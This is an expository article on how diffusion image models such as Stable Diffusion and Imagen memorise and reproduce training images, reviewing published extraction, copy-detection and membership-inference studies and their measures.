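# Memorisation and generalisation in diffusion image models: how training images are reproduced and how caption randomisation reduces it

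## How diffusion models generate images, and why perfect training would produce copies

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The training set of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, included a portrait captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produced almost the same portrait. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) obtained this and other near-copies by generating images in bulk and looking for repeats.

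Copies like this are rare. Most images that diffusion models produce match no training picture, and people use the models largely to make new images. Any explanation of the copies must therefore also explain why most outputs are new.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, defines the main terms. A model has memorised an image if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that image. Extraction means deliberately getting such a copy out of the model, while regurgitation means the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorisation happens during training, so a copied output is evidence that the model had already memorised the image. They add that a model can also learn by generalising over large numbers of training images without memorising any one of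 them.

### From noise to picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a clean image x, picks a time step t at random, draws a noise image ε whose every value comes from a standard normal distribution, and mixes the two:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 at t = 0, where the image is intact, to 0 at the last step, where only noise remains. The network receives x′ and t and estimates ε. Training reduces its loss, which is the squared error of that estimate, ‖ε − f(x′, t)‖², averaged over training images, time steps and draws of noise. Subtracting the noise from x′ and rescaling recovers the clean image, so estimating the noise also gives an estimate of the image. A network that does either is called a denoiser.

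This loss does not reward new pictures. The sampler, a program that runs the denoiser repeatedly, produces them by starting from pure noise that never contained a picture and removing some of the estimated noise at each step. In the simplest scheme in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), each step moves the current image part of the way towards the network's estimate of the clean one. With 50 steps, the first step covers 1/50 of the distance to the current estimate, the second covers 1/49, and the last covers all of it.

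One denoising step is usually not enough to generate an image. When the input is nearly all noise, many clean images could have produced it, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, which doesn't look like any of them. As the noise decreases, fewer clean images remain plausible and the estimate sharpens. Stable Diffusion takes these steps on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, then decodes the result into pixels.

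Conditioning lets the user influence what appears in the image. The network receives an extra input alongside the noisy image, such as a class label ("dog") or a caption. A separate language encoder first turns the caption into a list of numbers. Training uses the caption that came with each image, and the user's prompt replaces it during generation.

Most text-to-image systems then strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the label with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

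ε_guided = ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without)

At s = 1 this is the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, a method for finding copied regions in generated images, ran Stable Diffusion with s = 7.5, so that difference was multiplied by 7.5. Stronger guidance makes individual images look better, but it also makes images from the same prompt look more alike. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Ho and Salimans showed that it pushes each class away from the others and concentrates most of the class's probability in a smaller region.

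### The denoiser that minimises the loss

A short calculation gives the exact minimum of the training loss. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) presents it with a simpler kind of noise, where a noisy image x is a training image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noise level, and the training image is not faded. This convention differs from the one with fading only by a rescaling.

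Call the training images y₁ to y_N. A given x could have started as any of them, though a distant one is a less likely source because it would have needed an unusually large draw of noise. The loss splits into a separate problem for each x: choose the output D that minimises the squared distances from D to all the training images, each distance weighted by how likely that image is to have produced x. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average:

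D(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each weight falls exponentially with the squared distance between x and the training image, divided by twice the noise variance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates this with thin arrows from the noisy point to the clean points it may have come from, and one thick arrow for their weighted average.

The thick arrow points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. Up to scale, it is the score, which equals (D(x; σ) − x)/σ². The score computed from a finite training set with the formula above is called the empirical score, and a sampler that follows it is using the denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss.

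The textbook gives a one-dimensional example that can be worked by hand. The training set consists of two "images", the numbers −1 and +1, and the formula reduces to D = tanh(x/σ²). If the noisy input x is 0.4, its squared distance is 0.36 from +1 and 1.96 from −1.

At noise level 1, the weights are exp(−0.18) ≈ 0.84 for +1 and exp(−0.98) ≈ 0.38 for −1, so the nearer point counts a little over twice as much as the farther one. The estimate is (0.84 − 0.38)/(0.84 + 0.38) ≈ 0.38, which lies between the two training points and matches neither. At noise level 0.3, the variance is 0.09, and the same distances give weights in a ratio of about 7,250 to 1. The estimate is then about 0.9997, which is practically the training point +1.

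A two-step sampler shows how this affects generation. It starts with a value of 0.4 at noise level 1. The first step lowers the noise level to 0.3 and adds three tenths of the old value to seven tenths of the estimate, giving about 0.39. The estimate is now about 0.9996, and the last step makes this the final value. Starting at −0.4 would instead give about −1. Given enough steps, every starting value except exactly zero leads to one of the two training points.

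The same formula applies to a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which has nearly 800,000 dimensions instead of one, and to a training set that may hold millions of pictures. Late in sampling, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. Each step then moves the sample closer to that image, which raises its weight further. With enough steps, the sampler returns only training images, and the textbook compares such a model to a simple database of its training data.

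When the network also receives a caption, the ideal denoiser takes the same average over only the training images with that caption. If just one image has it, the denoiser returns that image at every noise level, including the first step from pure noise. Stable Diffusion sometimes behaves close to this in practice. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that when the model copies a picture, one sampling step is often enough to produce it, while ordinary prompts give a blur at that stage.

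Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress how much this differs from the rest of machine learning. An image classifier can fit all its training examples and still do well on new ones, but a denoiser that reaches its lowest possible loss can no longer generate anything new. That loss is still above zero, because the same noisy input can come from different pictures. In the example, the prediction of 0.38 is wrong whichever of the two points was the source.

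Working models have not reached that minimum. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a standard model on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, generated 10,000 images, and found no copies among them. A model that had minimised its loss exactly would have produced only copies. The trained model must have produced new images because something kept it from reaching the minimum. Marion and Wu think the main reason is that training on large datasets stops long before memorisation begins.

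### What counts as a copy

Disputes about copying often depend on how people define a copy. The strictest definition is the near-copy, a generated image that matches one training image within a stated threshold. Nasr and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lotz portrait differed from its original by 0.031, so the typical pixel was off by about 3 per cent of the full range.

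Template copies repeat a training picture's layout or background while some detail varies. Webster traced many of them to online shops, which publish the same photograph of a furnished room with different carpet colours. The model reproduces the room and changes the carpet. A plain pixel comparison can miss this, so Webster searched the training set for the closest pictures and masked out the region that varied before measuring. Among images from the first version of Stable Diffusion, he counted 71 exact copies, 45 template copies, and 37 exact copies of a picture that belonged to a different caption. Such counts depend on how carefully someone cleans the list. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) starts from Webster's examples, removes duplicates and mismatched captions, and keeps 70 whole-image copies and 24 template copies.

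A model can also copy part of a picture into an image that otherwise varies. Gu, Wang and Wang call this local memorisation, as opposed to global memorisation, in which the whole picture is reproduced. Local memorisation is not clearly separate from template copying. In their example, the copied content stays the same while the wall changes colour, and *From Modes to Memories* defines template examples as those that preserve only part of a picture's content or structure. Local copying is harder to detect and suppress than whole-image copying, according to earlier work reviewed in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). Webster's test missed patches of training images that appeared in new positions, as well as some outputs that were slightly different crops of a training picture, although anyone looking at the crops could see the copying.

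An image that shares only a subject or style with training images does not count as memorised. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produces a recognisable picture of him, but the four nearest training images are all more than 0.3 away from it, about ten times the distance between the Lotz portrait and its source. Nasr and colleagues therefore do not count the picture as memorised, though they warn that new but recognisable pictures of a person can still harm that person's privacy. A low count of copies does not settle such privacy complaints, or complaints about images that imitate an artist's style without reproducing any of the artist's pictures.

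There seems to be no sharp line between a copied template and an ordinary shared layout. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with three photographs of a coffee mug beside a phone. When the training pictures had deliberately crude overlays, the model reproduced the templates verbatim. When the overlays looked more natural, it no longer did so, but parts of the templates appeared in images for other prompts. Asked for a "Tea Cup", for example, the model drew cups in shapes absent from the training pictures. An observer who saw only those outputs would struggle to tell whether they were copies.

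### Novelty, fidelity and the usual measures

"Generalisation" in this field covers two properties, which Marion and Wu call novelty (the outputs are not copies of training data) and fidelity (they have the quality and variety of the real data). A model can have perfect novelty without fidelity by outputting pure noise, or high fidelity without novelty by returning its training images. A model generalises when it achieves both, and no single measure in common use captures that.

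Pixel distance from the training images is the most literal test of whether an output is new. It misses crops and moved patches, and it can falsely flag unrelated pictures that share a plain grey background. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Gu and colleagues used a relative version, which counts an output as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule agrees well with human judgement on small images, but it misses a copy if the original appears twice in the training set, because the nearest and second-nearest images are then equally far away.

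The SSCD score compares images using a network, the Self-Supervised Copy Detector, rather than pixel by pixel. The network turns each image into a list of numbers designed to stay similar when someone copies and alters the picture. The score is the cosine similarity between two such lists, with 1 for a perfect match. Many experimenters count any score above 0.5 as a copy, but the textbook and Marion and Wu use 0.6. Changing the threshold changes how many images count as copies, so rates from experiments with different thresholds can't be compared directly. The score can also be high for a picture that no pixel test would call a copy, such as a cartoon character in a new position. Gu and colleagues argue in *TACO* that one number for a whole image does not show which region the model copied. A small copied patch in an otherwise new picture may not raise the score above the threshold.

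Fidelity is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, a network trained to classify pictures, and measures the distance between the distributions of the two sets of outputs. A lower score is better. FID cannot detect copying, because training images are real images and a model that returns them scores well. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, FID was close to its best value in models that had memorised a large share of their data. Marion and Wu had expected FID to worsen once the model began copying, and thought that held-out test images might reveal the copying. They found that the distance to the training images was almost the same as the distance to the test images throughout training, even as the model switched from new pictures to copies. The training and test images come from the same source and lie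 close together, so generated images that are close to one set are also close to the other.

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP is a network trained to give matching images and captions similar representations, and the score is the similarity between the representations of the image and the prompt. The calculation doesn't use the training set. A copied image usually fits its original caption, so copying can leave the score high, and a defence that disrupts copying may even lower it. FID and the CLIP score can therefore show how much a defence reduces image quality, but copying needs a separate measure.

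Membership inference takes a given picture and tries to decide whether it was in the training set. An artist who suspects that a company used her work would want this test. Success shows that the model retains some trace of the picture, which may be only a slightly lower loss on it than on pictures outside the training set, but does not show that the model can produce it. Extraction is harder because it must get the model to produce a training picture without access to that picture, and Webster notes that it typically succeeds for very few images.

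## Extracting training photographs from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues searched the output of several diffusion models for copied objects as well as whole copied pictures. They counted a generated image as a copy if something in its foreground or background appeared identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. This definition includes template copies as well as near-copies.

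Finding such objects among millions of pictures requires a good detector, so the team compared ten image-matching networks on ten datasets. They made five of the datasets themselves, for example by pasting part of one photograph into another. A single similarity score for the whole image works badly when a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, because the picture should match both photographs even though they look nothing alike. Comparing images piece by piece and keeping the best match worked slightly better than SSCD, but SSCD was much faster, and the team used it for Stable Diffusion.

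Their results on other models gave little reason to expect copying in a very large one. Small models trained on only 300 or 3,000 celebrity portraits copied from them, but a model trained on the full collection produced no exact copies. A model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also produced none, and no similarity score passed 0.65 in 100,000 of its images.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of its training images. Its training data came from LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images gathered automatically from the web. Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from a part of LAION containing 12 million images, generated a picture from each caption, and compared the results with those 12 million images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD score above 0.5.

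None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was the prompt. The copied material came from other training images, often when the prompt contained a stock phrase. For example, prompts that included "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time.

Repetition in the training data also mattered. When the closest match to a generated picture scored above 0.5, the training image had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image from the 12 million. Across all generated pictures, however, the closest match had only 3.1 duplicates on average.

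The figure of 1.88 per cent may be too low, because the team searched less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. They missed a copy of *The Scream*, for example, because the painting was in a part of the training set they didn't search. The figure may also be too high for other prompts, because captions from LAION contain the phrases that trigger copies.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

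Nasr and colleagues used a stricter standard in the extraction that produced the Lotz portrait. Later papers usually call this extraction Carlini's attack, because the published version lists Nicholas Carlini first. The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A black-box attacker can submit prompts and see the resulting images, but can't choose the random noise from which the model starts. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can make it denoise any image. Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion as a black box.

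Both attackers know the captions of some training images. Few real attackers would know the captions in a private dataset, although captions in some fields, such as medical imaging, may follow a format that is easy to guess. Nasr and colleagues see their method mainly as a way to measure worst-case leakage.

They call a training image x extractable from a model f if an efficient algorithm A, which never receives x, can use the model to produce an image x̂ = A(f) that satisfies

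ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a distance between images and δ is a threshold. For Stable Diffusion, ℓ was the root-mean-square pixel distance and δ was 0.15.

A second definition accounts for repetition. A model has k-eidetically memorised an image if the image is extractable and at most k images in the training set lie within the threshold distance of it. For this count the team used a tighter threshold of 0.1. A small k is more worrying for privacy, because the model can reproduce a picture that appears in the training set in only one or a few versions. Some memorisation is expected when k is large, though it may still be a problem if the repeated picture is under copyright.

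### From 350,000 captions to about a hundred copies

The team began with duplicated images because they thought these were far more likely to be memorised. They give the size of Stable Diffusion's training set as 160 million images, far fewer than the two billion that Somepalli and colleagues report for the first stage of training. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they used CLIP to turn each image into a list of 512 numbers and looked for pairs with similar lists. They then chose the 350,000 most duplicated images and used their captions as prompts.

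The researchers generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all. To save time, they used a sampler that takes fewer, larger denoising steps, which is about ten times as fast but produces poorer images.

They then had to find the copies without looking at the training set. An ordinary prompt gives a different picture each time, because each run starts from different noise. If many of the 500 pictures are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised that picture. They linked every pair of near-identical images and searched for a clique, a group in which each image is linked to all the others. A clique of at least ten images marked the caption as a likely source of a copy.

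The team divided each image into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles, and kept the largest value. Two images therefore count as near-identical only if every pair of tiles is close, which avoids false matches between images that share a grey background.

The researchers compared the suspected copies with the originals only after this. They found 94 matches within the distance threshold, then inspected the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye and found 13 near-copies that the threshold had missed. Their preprint gives the total as 109, which later papers often repeat, but the published version corrects it to 107. The ranking was very reliable at the top, where it identified 50 copies with no false alarms.

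About one in 3,300 captions produced a confirmed copy, even though the team had chosen captions likely to do so. However, the method misses some copies. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* reports training images that appeared fewer than ten times among the pictures from a prompt, sometimes only once, which is too few for the clique test to flag.

Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58 per cent of the copied pictures. Another 17 per cent showed products for sale, 14 per cent were logos or posters, and most of the rest were other art or graphics. About 35 per cent carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. A further 61 per cent had no notice, though the website's general terms might still cover them. Several, including the Lotz portrait, had a Creative Commons licence that permits copying if the user gives credit, links to the licence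 and indicates any changes. Stable Diffusion can output such a picture without the credit, the link or a note of the changes.

Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million training images. A hundred copies is less than one in a million, so the model can memorise a repeated picture even when its copies are a tiny part of the data. The team searched only among duplicated pictures, so this result doesn't show how often the model memorises a picture that appears once.

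### Does Imagen memorise more?

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, which has 2 billion parameters compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. They took the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and applied the same clique test. Imagen had memorised 23 of the 1,000 images. The team did not publish the copied pictures because Google had trained Imagen partly on private data.

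They describe this as a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The overall rate is 2.3 per cent for Imagen and 0.03 per cent for Stable Diffusion, a difference of about 75 times. But Imagen's sample contains only the 1,000 most duplicated images, while Stable Diffusion's contains the 350,000 most duplicated. If duplication promotes copying, Stable Diffusion's own top 1,000 captions should have produced copies at a much higher rate than the whole 350,000 did.

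The overall rates therefore can't show which model memorises more of its heavily duplicated images. That depends on how many of Stable Diffusion's 107 copies came from those top 1,000 captions. If 23 did, the two models had the same rate. If all 107 did, Stable Diffusion's rate was 10.7 per cent, more than four times Imagen's.

The team also tested whether the models had memorised images that were not duplicated in the training set. They guessed that unusual images were the most likely to be memorised, so they ranked each training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, using CLIP's representation of the images. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, and each of the 3 appeared only once in the training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images.

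The difference in the number of images tested matters less here, because the 10,000 tested on Stable Diffusion include its own 500 most unusual. The result still rests on three pictures. If both models were equally likely to copy their 500 most unusual images and three copies turned up in total, all three would come from Imagen about one time in eight by chance. The other 9,500 failures on Stable Diffusion are some further evidence that the models differ, though those images were less unusual.

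Imagen probably memorises more of its unusual images than Stable Diffusion does, but the evidence is weaker than the headline rates suggest. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Each could plausibly increase memorisation, but the two models differ in all three, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The three unusual pictures are more useful as evidence that a large model such as Imagen can memorise a picture that has no duplicate.

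### Webster's one-step search

Generating 175 million images is expensive. Webster used the fact that copied pictures often appear after a single denoising step to do the search with far less computation. He began with the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION. For each caption c, he ran the denoiser D once on pure noise σε and measured how much the noise changed:

score(c) = ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖²

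A memorised caption tends to score high because the denoiser immediately replaces the noise with a sharp picture. Webster kept the 30,000 captions with the highest scores.

His next test needs only the ability to submit prompts and set the number of steps. He generated four one-step pictures from each caption, traced their edges, and checked whether the same edges appeared in the same places. Ordinary captions produce blurs with few edges or no recurring ones. He could then apply the clique test to 500 full generations from each of the most suspicious captions. He estimated that the edge test uses about 2,000 times fewer runs of the network than generating 500 full images for every caption.

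Other researchers have adopted Webster's names for his three classes of copy. An exact copy is a matching verbatim if the original's caption was the prompt, and a retrieval verbatim if the original had a different caption, so that Webster had to search the whole dataset for it. A template copy is a template verbatim. Exact copies came more often from pictures whose duplicates also shared a caption. The templates seemed to have few duplicates by the usual measures because the shops had changed part of the picture each time.

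Webster also released a list of 500 prompts suspected of triggering copies, which researchers have since used to test detectors and defences. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, treats all 500 as memorised. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that Webster had assigned only 345 of the 500 to one of his three classes, and only 86 to matching verbatims. Some prompts produce a copy only from particular starting noise. Others produce badly degraded images, or images that match a training picture other than the intended one. A defence may therefore appear to succeed on a prompt that never reliably triggered a copy.

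Kim and No kept the 86 "matching verbatim" prompts and added 372 prompts from another collection. Each added prompt had to reproduce a single training image from ten different noise seeds, with an SSCD similarity score of at least 0.5.

Models can also reproduce training images from prompts that aren't training captions. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* describes a search that combined 108 product phrases from online shops, such as "unisex t-shirts", with simple descriptions such as "Floral" or "Galaxy". Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template copy. Some of the copied templates showed real people who had modelled the clothes, and the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) describe a method that needs no prompt in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. They recovered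 stock photographs and shop templates by repeatedly adding noise to an image and removing it until the same picture kept returning.

The four prompt-based searches of the first version of Stable Diffusion compare as follows.

| Search | Prompts tested | Images per prompt | Copies found | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 training captions | 1 | about 170 | SSCD score above 0.5 |
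| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 training captions | 500 | 107 | Near-copies |
| Webster | 30,000 training captions, selected from 2 million | 4 one-step images, then 500 for the likeliest | 153 | Near-copies and template copies |
| *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* | 108 product phrases | about 100 | 67 | Distinct templates |

The smallest search found 67 templates in about 11,400 images, while the largest found 107 near-copies in 175 million. Much of that difference arises because the searches counted different things.

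### How often ordinary prompts produce copies

People who use an image generator rarely type captions from its training set. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) estimated how often users' own prompts produce copied material. They drew 100,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users, and generated images from them with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40 per cent of the dataset. About 1,200 of the generated images, or 1.2 per cent, had an SSCD score above 0.5.

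Some matches were unsurprising, such as a picture of the actor Jake Gyllenhaal from a prompt that named him. In other cases the prompt gave no hint of the original, as when a user asked for a "flower made of fire" on a black background and got an image that matched a picture of orchids.

The 1.2 per cent estimate contains errors in both directions. Some of the 1,200 images scored highly only because they had a simple texture, and a person would not call them copies. The search also missed some copies because it left out more than half of the training data and SSCD doesn't detect every match. Somepalli and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher.

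This 1.2 per cent rate is about 40 times the rate at which Nasr and colleagues found copies, although they had chosen captions likely to cause copying. But an SSCD score above 0.5 may mean only that one object or background matches a training image, while the extraction required nearly the whole picture to match and usually to recur at least ten times. The 1.2 per cent is best read as a rough rate of partial resemblance strong enough to be worth checking. The rate of near-copies from ordinary prompts must be much lower, and Webster judges that verbatim copying "appears to happen very rarely".

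Template copies may be more common in some kinds of ordinary use. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* reports that 818 of 1.8 million prompts in DiffusionDB contained one of its product phrases, as did 12,706 of 7.13 million prompts in a collection from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Of 35 short prompts tested from these two groups, 15 produced a template copy, including "Walter White wall mural". The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for all users, but it shows that people have typed prompts that trigger copies without apparently intending to.

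### Newer models

Later models seem to copy less, though the evidence is patchy. Webster's table lists 21 template copies and 4 exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set, but he writes in the text that he found no exact copies from this model. DeepFloyd IF, also trained on deduplicated data, gave 15 template copies and 2 exact ones. Midjourney v4 gave 8 template copies and 7 exact ones, 5 of which belonged to a different caption.

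These counts probably understate how much DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney had memorised. Webster tested both with prompts he had found using the first version of Stable Diffusion, and a prompt that triggers a copy in one model may not do so in another. He also entered only about 100 of these prompts into Midjourney, by hand. He tested Realistic Vision as well, a version of the first Stable Diffusion that others had trained further for photographic realism. It produced 90 exact copies, compared with 71 from the original, so a later release doesn't guarantee less copying.

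Many researchers credit Stable Diffusion 2's improvement to the removal of duplicates, but Kim and No argue that the main cause was an incidental change in how the text encoder fills the unused space after a short prompt.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 went further and removed near-duplicates from their training data. To check the effect, they trained small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and repeated the extraction on them, using 350,000 captions and 500 images per caption. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth. The test did not measure how often Stable Diffusion 3 itself copies training images.

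Researchers have not measured memorisation in the newest open models in a way that can be compared with the early ones. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of open image models, had "not yet been systematically examined" for memorisation. Part of the reason, according to Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues in *Finding DoRI* (2025), is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, so researchers can't run the same tests on other models. The team thinks that better-curated training data has made copying rarer in later models, which also makes such a set harder to collect.

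The more recent evidence consists mostly of examples. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* shows template copies from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, made using product phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. There were fewer copies than in older models, but the paper gives no rates and does not cover SDXL, a widely used model released between Stable Diffusion 2 and 3. The phrase "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", which had once produced almost exact copies, still produced a close resemblance in Midjourney v6.1. Given a phrase for a beach towel, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the shop's photograph, but it produced a distorted person in a recognisably similar pose. Someone who had not seen the older model's copy would have had little reason to suspect a source photograph.

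## Small models trained to test what leaks: the CIFAR-10 experiments

A copy extracted from Stable Diffusion shows that the model memorised a picture, but not what the model would have produced without that picture in its training set. Finding out requires a comparison model trained without the picture, and training one large model can cost millions of dollars. Nasr and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the 50,000 images. Each picture was in the training set of about half the models, so the team could compare models trained with and without it.

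Some of these models take a class label such as "cat" and the rest take no conditioning, so the experiments measure memorisation without the influence of captions.

### Why blue skies look like copies

The team generated 65,536 images from each model, a little over a million in total, and searched the training set for close matches to measure how many training images the models could reproduce. This was not an attack, because an attacker would not have the training set.

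Plain pixel distance did not work for finding copies. Even with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated image with a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images with skies were about as close. A genuine copy was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

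What distinguishes a copy is that one training image is much closer than the rest. The corrected distance measures this:

corrected distance = (distance to the training image) / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest training images)

A value below 1 means the training image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest training images are on average. For the genuine copy, the value is about 0.07/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7. If the 50 nearest images to the generated sky were 0.07 away on average, its value would be about 0.06/(0.5 × 0.07) = 1.7. The measure is also less sensitive to duplicates than Gu and colleagues' two-image rule, because one extra duplicate barely changes an average over 50.

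With this distance, Nasr and colleagues found that the models had reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

This rate probably does not apply to larger datasets. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) used the same corrected distance to check 100,000 images from each of 41 generative models of several kinds. Most of the models trained on CIFAR-10 produced exact copies. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying in models trained on ImageNet or on large collections of portraits and bedrooms, although some outputs repeated the content of a training picture with different pixels. CIFAR-10 is small and contains many duplicates, both of which encourage copying.

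### Identifying members by comparing models

Training lowers a model's loss on its training images, so the simplest form of membership inference computes the loss on an image and classifies the image as part of the training set if the loss is below some threshold. But a plain image can have a low loss even in a model that didn't train on it.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by comparing the loss with what is typical for that picture. The tester trains comparison models on random halves of the data, records the picture's loss in each, and groups the losses by whether the model was trained on the picture. The tester then fits a normal distribution to each group and checks which distribution makes the target model's loss more likely.

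Suppose the loss on a picture averages 0.026 in models trained with it and 0.030 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in both groups. A loss of 0.027 in the target model is then about 2.7 times as likely if the picture was in its training set. A tester who wants fewer false alarms can require a higher ratio.

A diffusion model has a different loss at each noise level, so Nasr and colleagues tried all 1,000 time steps. The test worked best between steps 50 and 300. They suggest that the prediction is easy for any picture at lower noise levels and too hard for any picture at higher ones. They used step 100 for the main results.

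The test identified 71 per cent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of images outside the training set. The best attacks on image classifiers identified fewer than 20 per cent of training images at the same false-alarm rate, though diffusion models often train for much longer than classifiers.

A false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent can be too high when few of the pictures are members. If 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000 were in the training set, the test would correctly flag about 71 and wrongly flag 99. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the basic test found only 7 per cent of members. Averaging the loss over several draws of noise, and over the picture and its mirror image, raised this to 44 per cent. In the same collection, this version of the test would correctly flag 44 pictures and wrongly flag about 10.

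Membership inference therefore exposed far more of the training set than extraction did. However, the tester must already have the image, full access to the model and enough similar data to train the comparison models.

### Do better models have to memorise more?

Nasr and colleagues repeated the membership test at different points in training. As FID improved, the share of training images identified at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. They warned that stronger future diffusion models may be even less private.

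FID improved because training continued, but longer training also meant more repetitions of each image. The test identified 5 per cent of members after 5 million training examples (about 200 passes through a half-dataset of 25,000 images) and 99 per cent after 102 million (about 4,000 passes). This experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of image quality, so repetition alone could have caused the leakage.

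Another approach is to compare finished models of different designs. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, train two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image in one pass, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's feedback, whereas a denoiser trains directly on reconstructing the training images.

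Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from each of seven models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10, and counted the distinct training images among them.

| Model | Type | FID (lower is better) | Training images reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
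| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

The 301 images amount to about one new copy per 3,500 samples. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain only a few, which helps explain why Gu and colleagues found none with their stricter rule.

The team concluded that better generative models tend to memorise more, but the table supports this only loosely. DiffBigGAN has a much better FID than E2GAN but reproduced fewer images, and StyleGAN-ADA matched the FID of the best diffusion model while reproducing half as many images.

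Equal FID may not mean equal quality, however. Stein and colleagues paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether images were real or generated. On three of the four datasets, including CIFAR-10, people mistook diffusion images for real ones more often than they did GAN images, yet the GANs often had better FID scores. The diffusion model with 301 copies may therefore have made better pictures than StyleGAN-ADA. This concern is weaker for CIFAR-10 than for the other datasets, because FID agreed better with human judgement there.

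Diffusion models also leaked more than GANs in the membership test. At a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, the test identified about 50 per cent of the diffusion models' training images, compared with less than 30 per cent for GANs. The GAN test used the discriminator's loss, so some of the difference may come from that test being weaker.

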